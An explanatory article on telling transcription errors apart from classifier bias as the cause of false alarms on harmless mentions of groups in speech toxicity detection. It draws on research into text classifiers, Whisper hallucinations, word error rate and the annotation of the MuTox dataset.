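# Transcription Error or Classifier Bias: Finding the Source of False Alarms on Group Mentions in Speech Toxicity Detection

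## Why a speech filter can flag harmless talk about a group

Speech toxicity detection is the automatic screening of spoken language for insults, threats, hate speech and other abuse. Many systems use a cascaded pipeline, in which automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns the audio into text and a text classifier then scores the text for toxicity. Voice chat in online games and speech translation are obvious uses. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) mentions the need to check that a translation adds no toxicity that the source lacked, and also the screening of responses that language models generate.

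Text classifiers have a well-documented tendency to flag harmless sentences because they mention women, Muslims, gay people or some other group. A cascaded pipeline inherits this tendency, and its classifier works only from a transcript, which may be wrong. When the system flags a harmless remark about Muslims, the fault could lie with either the speech recognizer or the classifier, and a developer can't tell which from the flag alone.

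### From audio to flag

One clip that Bell and colleagues annotated contains the Spanish sentence "Él era una persona muy mala, mató a muchos judíos". The speaker says that a man was very bad and killed many Jews. The annotators judged the clip not toxic and recorded that it mentions a religious group, which makes it a benign sample with a group mention.

In a cascaded pipeline, the ASR software converts this audio into a string of ten words. The classifier then gives the string a score from 0 to 1, say 0.74. The operator sets the threshold above which a score counts as toxic. The system would flag this clip at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8.

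The operator decides what happens after a flag. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, list deletion, temporary holds, warning labels and exclusion from recommendations. Some operators send only the cases near the threshold to a human. The same false alarm can therefore do different kinds of harm. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, even describe a site where it would help the people whose comments are misjudged. If moderators there review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, comments containing the word "gay" may appear sooner than others.

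The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate (WER). It adds up the words that the transcriber substituted, deleted or inserted and divides by the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the software drops "muy" from the Spanish sentence and writes "judío" for "judíos", it makes one deletion and one substitution in ten words, a word error rate (WER) of 20%. WER weights every word equally, so losing "very" raises it as much as losing "Jews".

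Toxicity is harder to define. Dixon and colleagues called a comment toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive people out of a discussion. Bell and colleagues used the guidelines of MuTox, the multilingual speech dataset their clips come from. The guidelines cover language that people typically consider offensive, threatening or harmful, including plain profanity and pornographic talk. Under them, swearing about the whole human race is toxic even though it targets no particular group. A benign sample is one that human annotators judged not toxic, so any count of false alarms depends on the definition they were given.

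The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign samples that the system flags. Suppose a test set has 1,000 benign clips, 200 of which contain a group mention. If the system flags 30 of those 200 and 40 of the other 800, the FPR is 15% on clips with a group mention and 5% on clips without one. The FPR gap is the first rate minus the second, here 10 percentage points. This gap is not visible in the overall FPR, which is 7% (70 of 1,000).

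The subtraction is necessary because some classifiers flag a large share of harmless text. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested large language models (LLMs) as content moderators. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both flagged a harmless sentence in which somebody describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Group-mention bias could explain this, but Llama flagged 85% of all the benign items in the benchmark and Mistral flagged 40%. Hu gives no rates by group, so we can't tell from this example whether the mention contributed to the flags.

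An FPR gap also depends on the threshold used to measure it. If the threshold is high enough, the system flags nothing, so the gap is zero even though the filter catches no toxic speech.

### Why group words raise the score

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, were building a classifier for comments on Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man" because the word "gay" was disproportionately common in the toxic comments used for training. It appeared in 3% of them but in only 0.5% of all 127,820 training comments.

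A little arithmetic shows how strong a cue that is. In a held-out sample of the same data, raters had judged 9.6% of comments toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, the share of toxic comments among those containing "gay" was about

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A classifier that labeled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would have been right about half the time, perhaps more, though this estimate is rough because the inputs are rounded. People often attack gay men online, and the data had too few harmless comments using the word to teach the classifier the difference. The imbalance varied by group. "Muslim" was twice as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, while "feminist" and "atheist" were no more common in toxic comments than overall.

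To test whether the imbalance was really the cause, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, choosing passages that contained the worst-affected terms. They then ran the retrained classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by slotting identity terms into fixed templates, and computed

Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

the sum, over all terms t, of the distance between the overall FPR and the FPR on sentences with that term. The sum fell by 29%. Adding 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages instead made it slightly worse, so extra data as such was no help. Overall accuracy barely moved. This is good evidence that skewed training data produced a sizeable part of the bias, though most of the variation between terms survived the treatment.

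Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, moved from artificial sentences to real comments. They had crowd workers rate 1.8 million online comments for toxicity and label 450,000 of them by the groups they referred to. This dataset, Civil Comments, is still a standard resource. The raters found 8% of all comments toxic, against 14% of those that mention women, 21% of those that mention transgender people and 28% of those that mention homosexuality. These proportions do not fully explain the skew in classifiers' scores. Comments that mention men were toxic 15% of the time, nearly double the average, yet "male" was among the identities with the least skew.

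Borkan and colleagues also defined a measure that does not depend on one threshold. Their BPSN AUC (for "background positive, subgroup negative") is the probability that a random toxic comment that does not mention the group gets a higher score than a random harmless comment that does. A perfect classifier reaches 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. On the artificial sentences, the first version of Perspective API, Jigsaw's public toxicity scorer, got 0.43 for "homosexual", so a harmless sentence with that word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. After Jigsaw retrained the scorer with added harmless examples, the figure rose to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". On real comments, the results improved for short comments but changed much less across comments of all lengths.

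### The evidence from recent services

Commercial services still have this well-known fault. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five of them, from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. The services still relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, and they flagged too much harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. The most extreme result came from Google's service on ToxiGen, a dataset of partly machine-generated statements about groups. The dataset contained 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and the service flagged 385 of the 400 as toxic. At least 185 of those must have been harmless, since only 200 were toxic. The service's false positive rate on the whole dataset was 39%.

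Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that when they compare FPRs between groups, the sentences differ as well as the groups. If the harmless sentences about one group include more borderline cases, its FPR will be higher even if the classifier is unbiased. Swapping the group word while keeping the rest of the sentence avoids this problem. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier audit of four of the services by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, found that such swaps raised the toxicity score for most minorities, most consistently for LGBTQ+ terms, but by fairly small amounts. Small shifts can still change many decisions when scores lie close to the threshold. It may also be that the group word explains only part of the large differences in FPR and the surrounding sentences explain the rest.

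Other audits have found similar problems. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five services, four of them made for generative AI, and found that they wrongly suppressed identity-related speech more often than other speech. The services tended to flag content about disability as self-harm or a health matter, and non-Christian religious content as violent or hateful. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems, including several LLMs, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences covering 125 groups. The systems gave markedly different scores to identical sentences, and they disagreed especially widely about certain groups. Changing the classifier in a pipeline may therefore change which groups are affected by false alarms, even if the transcripts stay the same.

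Training a new classifier on the old data reproduces the fault. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small language model on Civil Comments and got an overall error rate of 5.35%. The rate was 16.5 percentage points higher on comments that mention gay or lesbian people than on comments that mention no group, and about 20 points higher on comments that mention white people. These figures count both missed toxicity and false alarms, but Surana's BPSN AUC for gay and lesbian mentions, 0.80 against an overall AUC of 0.94, suggests that many of the extra errors are false alarms.

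Platforms are replacing Perspective API with LLMs that receive the moderation policy as written instructions, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026). Chance and Chang tested eight such models on 300 posts containing slurs. Some of the slurs were "reclaimed", meaning that members of the insulted group use the word among themselves with pride or affection. None of the models agreed reliably with annotators from the communities concerned.

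### Whom the speech is about and who is speaking

A group mention is a reference in speech to a demographic group or one of its members, whoever the speaker is. "My neighbour is a Muslim" contains one. The FPR gap measures bias against group mentions, which concerns what is said. This is easily confused with bias against speakers, which concerns voice and manner. For example, a system may treat a Nigerian accent or African American English worse even when the topic is the weather. Reclaimed slurs are a borderline case because annotators cannot judge the content without knowing who is speaking. Bell and colleagues told their annotators not to guess at speakers' identities, so such clips typically ended up with the label "Cannot say".

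Speaker bias can enter a pipeline during both transcription and classification. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ASR produces worse transcripts for some accents and that text classifiers rate African American English as more toxic. In *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Masud and Chakraborty (2022) distinguish this dialect problem from confusing the disclosure of an identity with an attack on one, and add that the two problems often occur together.

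Bias related to group mentions and bias related to accent can mix in the data because people often talk about their own group. If the speakers who mention a certain group also tend to have an accent that the ASR software handles badly, their harmless remarks will reach the classifier with more errors, and the effect of accent will show up in the FPR gap for mentions. A developer with records of speakers' accents or dialects can check for this by comparing clips from speakers with similar ones.

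### Transcriber or classifier

If the system flags the earlier sentence about the man who killed many Jews, the transcription explanation is that the ASR software transcribed the words incorrectly and produced text that really does look abusive, and the classifier gave that text a sensible score. Such errors create an FPR gap only if they are more frequent or more damaging in harmless speech that mentions groups than in other harmless speech. The remedy would then be to improve the transcriber, for instance by training it on more recordings that contain the names of groups, or to replace it.

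If the classifier is at fault, the transcript was right, and the score was high because "judíos" had mostly appeared in toxic examples during training. A better transcriber would produce the same ten words, and the classifier would flag them again. The engineer should rebalance the training data, as Dixon and colleagues did, or look for another classifier.

Misidentifying the source of false alarms wastes money and can do harm. An engineer who blames the classifier for false alarms caused by bad transcripts may retrain it to give low scores to abusive-looking text, and the filter will then miss real abuse. Transcription errors and classifier bias may each contribute to the gap. A developer can estimate their shares by running the same classifier on automatic transcripts and on human-corrected ones.

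The audits of text services found the bias in written text, where no transcriber was involved, so the classifier is the more likely source of the false alarms. But those audits cannot measure how much a transcriber adds. Measuring that requires speech annotated for both toxicity and group mentions. Bell and colleagues found no existing speech toxicity dataset that recorded which groups the speakers mentioned, so they annotated 1,954 English and Spanish clips themselves.

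## How transcription errors create or hide false alarms

Transcription errors can cause false alarms, but they can also prevent them by removing the word that would have triggered a biased classifier. The outcome depends on which words the ASR software gets wrong.

### What can go wrong in a transcript

Speech recognition software may insert toxic words that nobody said. In one recording, a speaker described a woman phoning her father to get a pet down from a tree. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, transcribed this correctly and then added that the others "sat next to her and fondled her". *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) lists many such additions.

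Transcription can also turn a harmless word into a similar-sounding slur or obscenity. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'BEACH' TO 'BITCH'*, found a toy's "beach towel" transcribed as "bitch towel", and "strong and brave" as "strong and rape". If somebody describes a Muslim family's day at the beach, the same error gives the classifier a sentence that mentions a religious group and contains a sexist insult.

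Losing a small word can be just as bad. "I don't hate gay people" becomes a declaration of hatred if the software drops "don't". If it drops "my uncle says" from "My uncle says women can't drive", the uncle's opinion becomes the speaker's. Some products may make these losses more likely. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of eleven ASR systems on the same audio, found that clean-up settings wrote the message the speaker meant rather than every word. The damage also depends on the classifier, since a filter that only looks for words on a list gives the same result with or without "don't".

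Finally, the software may drop or replace the group term itself. If "my neighbour is a Muslim" is transcribed as "my neighbour is a muslin", a classifier's bias against the word "Muslim" cannot cause a false alarm. The eleven systems in *Beyond Word Error Rate* transcribed names correctly less often than other words. Terms such as "Rohingya" and "Yazidi" are uncommon names, so the software probably drops or replaces them more often than "women" or "black".

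An error of this last kind hides the classifier's bias. Suppose a classifier flags 15% of benign clips when the group term appears in the transcript and 5% when it doesn't. If the ASR software loses the term in 20 out of 200 clips, we should expect

180 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.05 = 28

false alarms, an FPR of 14%. A human who checks the transcripts against the audio and repairs them puts the term back in all 200, and the FPR rises to 15%. The corrected transcripts are better and produce more false alarms.

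### When errors widen the gap

Let *c* be the share of benign clips that the system flags only because of a transcription error, and *h* the share that escape a flag only because of one. Then

FPR on automatic transcripts = FPR on corrected transcripts + *c* − *h*

Write *m* for clips with a group mention and *o* for the others. The transcription part of the FPR gap, meaning the gap on automatic transcripts minus the gap on corrected ones, is

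(*c*ₘ − *h*ₘ) − (*c*ₒ − *h*ₒ)

Suppose the FPR on corrected transcripts is 12% for clips with a group mention and 4% for the rest. If transcription errors create false alarms in another 2% of each kind of clip and hide none, the rates rise to 14% and 6%, but the gap is still 8 points. Errors widen the gap only if they raise the FPR more for clips with a group mention, because they are more frequent or more damaging there.

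Transcription errors quite plausibly do more damage when the classifier is already biased. Suppose it gives a harmless sentence with the word "gay" a score of 0.6 and a similar sentence without it 0.2, and the threshold is 0.7. A transcription error that adds 0.15 to both scores pushes only the first sentence over the threshold. The gap in false alarms therefore grows even though errors are equally common in both kinds of clip. Correcting the transcript removes this false alarm, so it counts towards the share attributed to transcription, although it would not have occurred without the classifier's bias.

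There is little evidence on whether harmful errors are more frequent around group mentions. The closest measurement comes from *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which describes a speech and text translation model and reports how often translations of sentences about various groups contained toxic words when the originals had none. In translation from speech to text, the rate was 0.62% for terms about sexual orientation and 0.37% for terms about age, the lowest category. The highest rate, 0.79%, was for nonsense words that name no group, so unfamiliar words may cause as many of these errors as sensitive ones. The counts also rely on lists of toxic words, which produce many false positives. Even if the counts are accurate, a difference of a quarter of a percentage point between groups is small compared with the classifier biases found in text.

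### Obscenities in children's videos

Ramesh and colleagues studied how often ASR software inserts bad language into transcripts of children's videos. They collected 7,013 English-language videos from 24 channels, including Sesame Street and Ryan's World. Where they could, they obtained two transcripts of each video, one from YouTube's automatic captions (made by Google) and one from Amazon Transcribe. They searched the transcripts for 1,301 taboo words and found at least one in 2,768 Google transcripts and 3,672 Amazon transcripts.

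These totals greatly overstate the problem. The list still contained "ho", which can be an insult or part of Santa Claus's laugh. Ramesh and colleagues had compiled it from two older lists, both of which counted the group mentions "gay" and "queer" as bad language. For a stricter count, the researchers picked 16 words that are unambiguously unsuitable for children. These produced only 57 cases in the Google transcripts but 813 in the Amazon ones.

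Two annotators then listened to 100 randomly chosen passages whose transcripts contained one of five such words, among them "shit", "crap" and "rape". None of the words was in the audio, so nearly all the hits for these words were probably errors. One transcription service produced about fourteen times as many of these hits as the other on the same videos. Both services have had years to improve, so the ratio may be quite different today.

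Discarding words with low confidence scores isn't enough to prevent these errors, because Amazon's service gave many of the taboo words high scores. The annotators noticed that errors tended to occur with background music, songs, baby talk, children's voices and speakers of English as a second language. The services also produced transcripts for many of the videos without speech, and a few of those transcripts contained toxic language.

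Ramesh and colleagues showed that ASR software can make harmless speech look obscene, and does so fairly often when the audio is difficult. They did not run a toxicity classifier or record which groups the speakers mentioned, so their counts can't be used to estimate the FPR gap.

### Passages that nobody spoke

Whisper sometimes adds whole phrases or sentences that, unlike misheard words, resemble nothing in the audio. Researchers call these hallucinations. They matter because Whisper is so widely used. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) puts downloads of its large-v3 version at about 4.6 million a month, eight times as many as its nearest open rival. Whisper also produced the original transcripts of the clips that Bell and colleagues annotated.

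In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews through Whisper. Roughly 1% of the transcriptions contained passages that no one had spoken. The researchers found these by transcribing each segment twice and looking for added text that differed between the two runs, so they missed any invented text that was the same in both.

They judged 38% of the hallucinations harmful, but a toxicity filter should not react to all of these. Some contain made-up names and illnesses, or phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" that might mislead a reader about who is speaking. The most relevant category here, which covers violence, sexual content and demographic stereotypes, made up 19% of the hallucinations, or about one transcription in 400. In one case a speaker said that traffic was sometimes frightening, and Whisper continued with "some men are homeless".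 If a classifier flagged that transcript because of the word "homeless", the false alarm would count among the clips without a group mention, since the speaker mentioned no group, and would narrow the FPR gap.

Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or other brain injury. Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of their segments and 1.2% of the control group's. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the difference partly to pauses, because 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group.

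In December 2023, the team retested the 187 segments that had caused hallucinations, and only 12 still did. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by the same group, found 56 hallucinations in Whisper's transcripts, 53 of them in recordings of people with aphasia, and none in the transcripts from five rival services. Although published in 2026, this audit used transcripts from October 2023.

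More recent tests use audio that contains no speech, so that any word in the output must be an invention:

| Source | System | Audio without speech | Share of clips that produced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | 301,317 clips of noises, natural sounds and silence | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | 42 clips of near-silence | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | 600 clips of music | 97.0% |
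| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | 1,168 clips of other sounds | 89.9% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR | A collection of noise recordings | 25.2% to 29.3% |

Most of the invented text is harmless. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found that "thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of it, though the collection also includes an obscene threat. The likely cause is the training data. According to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), nobody checked that data by hand, so it may pair silence or music with arbitrary text. The three newer systems tested in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) have the same problem, which Koenecke and colleagues believed in 2024 was specific to OpenAI.

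Hallucination rates for pure noise do not carry over to ordinary recordings. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for obvious failures, such as words in places where a speech detector found no voice. These appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of noisy YouTube audio, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube audio cut closely around the speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added background sound before or after the speech. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the files with one second of added sound and in 44.5% of those with 30 seconds. Transcripts of a game's voice chat with open microphones could therefore contain far more hallucinations than transcripts of a closely cut test set, unless the operator cuts out the silences first.

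Inventions over silence and noise probably raise the FPR for all kinds of speech without changing the gap much, since there is no obvious reason why a pause after a remark about Muslims should produce more invented abuse than a pause after a remark about football. Clip length could be an exception, because a longer clip has more chances to contain a group mention. In Koenecke and colleagues' data, each additional word raised the odds of a hallucination by about 6%, but Mei and colleagues found a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

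### Why the word error rate is a poor guide

Suppose three transcribers each make one error in the ten-word sentence "My Muslim neighbours took the kids to the beach yesterday". The first leaves out a "the", the second writes "muslin" for "Muslim", and the third writes "bitch" for "beach". All three transcripts have a WER of 10%, but the missing article changes nothing, while "muslin" may prevent a false alarm and "bitch" may well cause one.

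Word error rates (WERs) are now quite low. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports an overall rate of about 4.4% for the best systems, with about 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. A 5% rate means an average of one error in every two ten-word sentences, and the effect of that error depends heavily on where it falls.

Several studies have run the same task on transcripts from different ASR systems. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested software that judges from transcripts of phone calls whether two speakers are the same person. It compared five automatic transcribers with error rates from 14% to 32%. One of the best models reached an AUC of 0.711 on human transcripts and 0.716 on the automatic transcripts with the most errors. Its AUC was highest, at 0.739, on transcripts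 with a 21% error rate and lowest, at 0.669, on those with a 26% error rate.

This is partly because most of the errors fell on small words and fillers, such as "yes" for "yeah". A toxicity classifier can usually ignore these too, although an error on a small word like "not" could matter. The comparison is imperfect, because a misspelling that reflects a speaker's odd pronunciation can help to identify the speaker but doesn't help to judge toxicity. *Me, myself, and ire* (Culnan, Park et al., 2021) tested three transcribers on a task closer to toxicity detection, the detection of emotion, sarcasm and personality. Transcription errors substantially harmed performance, but WER correlated poorly with the amount of harm.

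However, there is good evidence that transcription error rates can predict performance on later tasks. In *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025), which tested intent and topic classification on German utterances, the accuracy lost to transcription closely followed the error rate, with absolute correlations between 0.72 and 0.98. *PARSA-Bench* (2026) found that models with a lower WER in Persian did better at translation and reading comprehension, which depend mainly on the words, but the pattern was much weaker for tasks that depend on tone of voice or cultural knowledge.

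Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They added increasing noise to spoken questions, and four language models' answers got steadily worse as the share of wrong characters rose from 3% to 50%. Over such a wide range, the error rate predicts average performance well. But on 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character each, one of the models scored 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.82 on the full set of questions in their original wording. In one case, a single wrong character turned a question about the Qing dynasty into one about "the first dynasty".

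WER is therefore useful for rejecting a very bad transcriber but much less useful for choosing between good ones. Even the ranking can depend on how the evaluator cleans the transcripts before counting errors. On speech from people with aphasia, Mei and colleagues found that Whisper had a lower WER than Amazon's service after light cleaning, but a higher one when they also removed fillers and repetitions.

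The FPR gap is even harder to predict from WER, because it depends on how errors differ between two sets of clips. A transcriber with a 4% WER could make most of its mistakes on group names, while one with an 8% WER could get every group name right.

### When speakers talk about their own group

ASR software makes many more errors for some speakers than for others. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, report that it often makes more errors for speakers of stigmatized varieties such as African American English. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), the average error rate across several systems was 0.7% for speakers of US English and 14.3% for Vietnamese speakers, on a measure similar to WER. All six services that Mei and colleagues tested had a WER 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with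 aphasia than for the control group. The error rate was also about 5 points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers with otherwise similar characteristics and recordings. In *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), a study of German speech, ASR made more errors for speakers with mild cognitive impairment than for healthy speakers, and the most for speakers with dementia.

Because people often talk about their own group, these differences can enter the FPR gap for mentions. Imagine that transcription errors cause a false alarm in 1% of harmless clips from speakers whom the software transcribes well and in 4% of clips from speakers whom it transcribes badly. If the badly transcribed speakers supply 60% of the clips with a group mention but only 10% of the others, the rates are

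with a group mention: 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 1% = 2.8%

without: 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.3%

Transcription has widened the gap by 1.5 percentage points, although the group terms themselves caused no errors. Correcting the transcripts would remove those 1.5 points, so they count toward the transcription part of the gap. The transcriber needs training on more recordings of the speakers it handles badly, and extra recordings of group names from other speakers would not help much.

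Transcription errors can also hide false alarms. If the software garbles the word "Rohingya" mainly when Rohingya people say it, a classifier biased against the word will rarely receive it from them. Their harmless remarks then avoid false alarms, but more accurate transcription would expose these speakers to the classifier's bias.

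## Building a test set with corrected transcripts

Bell and colleagues compared automatic and corrected transcripts on part of MuTox, and their annotation method is worth copying with some changes. Their annotators listened to each clip, judged whether it was toxic and recorded the groups it mentioned before seeing the automatic transcript. They then corrected the transcript and afterwards settled their disagreements. Each of these steps can bias the comparison, as can the choice of audio.

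### Choosing the audio

*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) contains 20,000 labeled clips each in English and Spanish and about 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. The English and Spanish audio comes from Common Voice, a public collection of transcribed speech, and from speech gathered automatically from the web.

To get enough toxic clips, the researchers first ran Detoxify, an open-source text classifier, on the transcripts. They picked likely toxic clips by sampling across Detoxify's categories of toxicity, and likely clean ones from clips whose scores were all below 0.5. Listeners then found toxicity in 16% of the English clips and 19% of the Spanish ones. Bell and colleagues used the smallest labeled portion, which has 1,954 clips (973 English and 981 Spanish).

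Detoxify is also one of the classifiers that Bell and colleagues later tested, so its own scores had helped to choose its test. To see what this can do, take the earlier example of 1,000 benign clips, in which the system flagged 30 of the 200 with a group mention and 40 of the other 800. Suppose that the system used Detoxify with a threshold of 0.5. A test set made only of clips that scored below 0.5 would contain none of the 70 false alarms, and the FPR gap would be zero. Now suppose that the builder kept all 70 high-scoring clips, hoping that they were toxic, but only one in five of the others. The rates would be

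with a group mention: 30 / (30 + 34) ≈ 47%

without: 40 / (40 + 152) ≈ 21%

The true gap of 10 points has become 26.

MuTox's benign clips include both clean candidates and toxic candidates that listeners cleared. Costa-jussà and colleagues do not state the proportions, so the direction of the error is uncertain. The clean candidates may partly explain the low FPR that Bell and colleagues measured for Detoxify. Other classifiers should be less affected, since their scores only partly follow Detoxify's, with a correlation of 0.49 for the text version of MuTox's own classifier and 0.26 for ETOX, which looks for words on a list.

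Selecting clips this way also distorts the comparison between transcripts. A clean candidate caused no false alarm at 0.5 on the transcript used to select it, so if the developer later tests that transcript at the same threshold, correcting it can add false alarms but never remove any. The selection filters out errors like "bitch towel" but leaves in errors like "muslin". Clips picked for their high scores have the opposite problem.

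Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may favor toxicity visible in text, but argue that using different classifiers and thresholds reduces this bias. For English and Spanish, however, they describe selection with Detoxify alone. The released file gives each clip's transcript and Detoxify score, according to a copy of its description on DagsHub, a site for sharing datasets. A developer could use these to examine the effect by counting how many benign clips score above and below 0.5, separately for those with and without a group mention.

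It is better to draw the benign clips at random from the audio that the filter will handle. If the builder needs a classifier to help find rare cases, they should record how often they picked each kind of clip and weight the results accordingly. In the example, counting each low-scoring clip five times restores the true rates of 15% and 5%. Weighting cannot correct the set that left out high-scoring clips altogether.

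Searching automatic transcripts for words like "Muslim" finds only the group mentions that the ASR software transcribed correctly. Choosing recordings by their source, such as a podcast about religion, avoids this.

Short clips can also lose context before transcription. MuTox contains only clips of 2 to 8 seconds, because annotators struggled to understand shorter ones and longer ones gave them too much to judge at once. Clips this short can cut "my uncle says" from "My uncle says women can't drive." The corrected transcript then lacks the phrase too, so a resulting false alarm counts toward the classifier part of the gap, although neither the transcriber nor the classifier had the missing words.

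Bell and colleagues' annotators also noticed that many clips came from sermons or Bible readings. A preacher at a microphone is probably easier to transcribe than several players shouting over a game, so transcription may contribute less to the gap in MuTox than it would in voice chat. The groups mentioned differ too. The annotators' list includes Christians, Jews and Muslims but no disability, so the set can't be used to test for bias against mentions of disabled people.

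### Judging toxicity by ear

Three annotators per language, all among the study's authors, listened to the clips. They tried out the procedure on 20 clips, which they later discarded. For each clip in the real set, they first answered "Yes", "No" or "Cannot say" to whether the audio contained toxicity. Answering all the questions took 30 to 45 seconds per clip, so each annotator spent 8 to 12 hours on about 950 clips, not counting the later reviews.

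The interface hid the transcript until the annotator had answered every other question, so that transcription errors would not influence the labels. An annotator who reads "bitch towel" when the speaker said "beach towel" may mark a harmless clip as toxic. The clip then leaves the benign set and the classifier's flag counts as correct, so the test misses the kind of false alarm it was meant to find. If the software drops an insult, an annotator who relies on the transcript may label the clip benign. Correcting the transcript then restores the insult, the classifier rightly flags the clip, and the correction appears to have caused a false alarm.

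People may also judge the same words differently when they hear them rather than read them. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) cites earlier work in which people's preferences differed between speech and text, and notes that listening takes more mental effort than reading. When Bell and colleagues' annotators met to review difficult clips, many ambiguous ones became clearer once they considered the original audio. Bell and colleagues recommend that annotators rely mainly on the sound.

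The definition of toxicity needs particular care when speech mentions groups. Bell and colleagues' annotators agreed that describing violence, as a news report does, is not in itself violent or bullying language. That rule applies to the earlier sentence about the man who killed many Jews. News about attacks often names the victims' religion or ethnicity, so a panel without such a rule could remove many harmless group mentions from the benign set.

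Quotations were harder to label. In one clip, somebody says that a person has to stop being gay for God to be okay with them. The annotators were unsure whether this was the speaker's own view, but they leaned toward marking it as toxic. They also marked as toxic a recognizable Bible passage containing a demand that the wicked people of Gibeah be handed over to be killed. A church that streams its services might well consider a flag on that passage a false alarm, but this test set counts it as a correct detection.

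The choice of annotators can also change the result. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of the group a text was about with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than group members did, and content about Asian people as less toxic. A panel of outsiders might so label as toxic some remarks about gay people that gay annotators would call harmless, and a filter that flagged those remarks would appear less biased than it is. Bell and colleagues' six annotators described their ethnicity as White, Hispanic, White/Hispanic or Middle Eastern, so it would be worth having some Black annotators check the labels, at least for mentions of Black people.

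### What counts as a group mention

Annotators should also listen to the audio when they label group mentions. If "my neighbour is a Muslim" is transcribed as "my neighbour is a muslin", an annotator who reads only the transcript would label the clip as having no group mention, and the count would leave out the hidden false alarm.

Bell and colleagues asked whether the audio referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a gender, sexuality, religious group, racial or ethnic group, disability or social class. Their definition is broad, as some of the examples they wrote for the annotators show:

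| Example | Group mention? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Jimmy's best friend is gay" | Yes | Mentions a specific queer person |
| "The guy killed his houseplant" | Yes | Mentions a specific man |
| "She crossed the road" | Yes | The pronoun refers to a woman |
| "Llámala, por favor" ("Call her, please") | Yes | The ending "-la" refers to a woman |
| "They went to the party together" | No | The plural pronoun is gender-neutral |
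| "Alex went shopping" | No | The name is gender-neutral |

This definition is reasonable for a general audit, since a system could treat "she" worse than "they". But it groups together words that a classifier probably handles very differently. "She" appears in many harmless comments, so a classifier is less likely to learn it as a sign of abuse than "gay".

Suppose 300 benign clips contain a group mention. In 280 of them, the only mention is a pronoun or a word like "guy", and the system flags 14 (5%), the same rate as for clips without a mention. The other 20 contain terms such as "gay" or "Muslim", and the system flags 6 (30%). The FPR is 6.7% over all 300 clips, which is 1.7 percentage points higher than for clips without a mention, but for the 20 clips it is 25 points higher. If correcting the transcripts prevented three of those six false alarms, the FPR for the 20 clips would fall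 by half, but the FPR over all 300 would fall by only one point.

Bell and colleagues' comparison of automatic and corrected transcripts gives one FPR for all clips that mention a group, so it can't show differences between groups. Elsewhere they give separate rates for some groups, including women and Muslims, but even these can combine terms with different rates. The rate for women, for example, covers both "she" and "woman".

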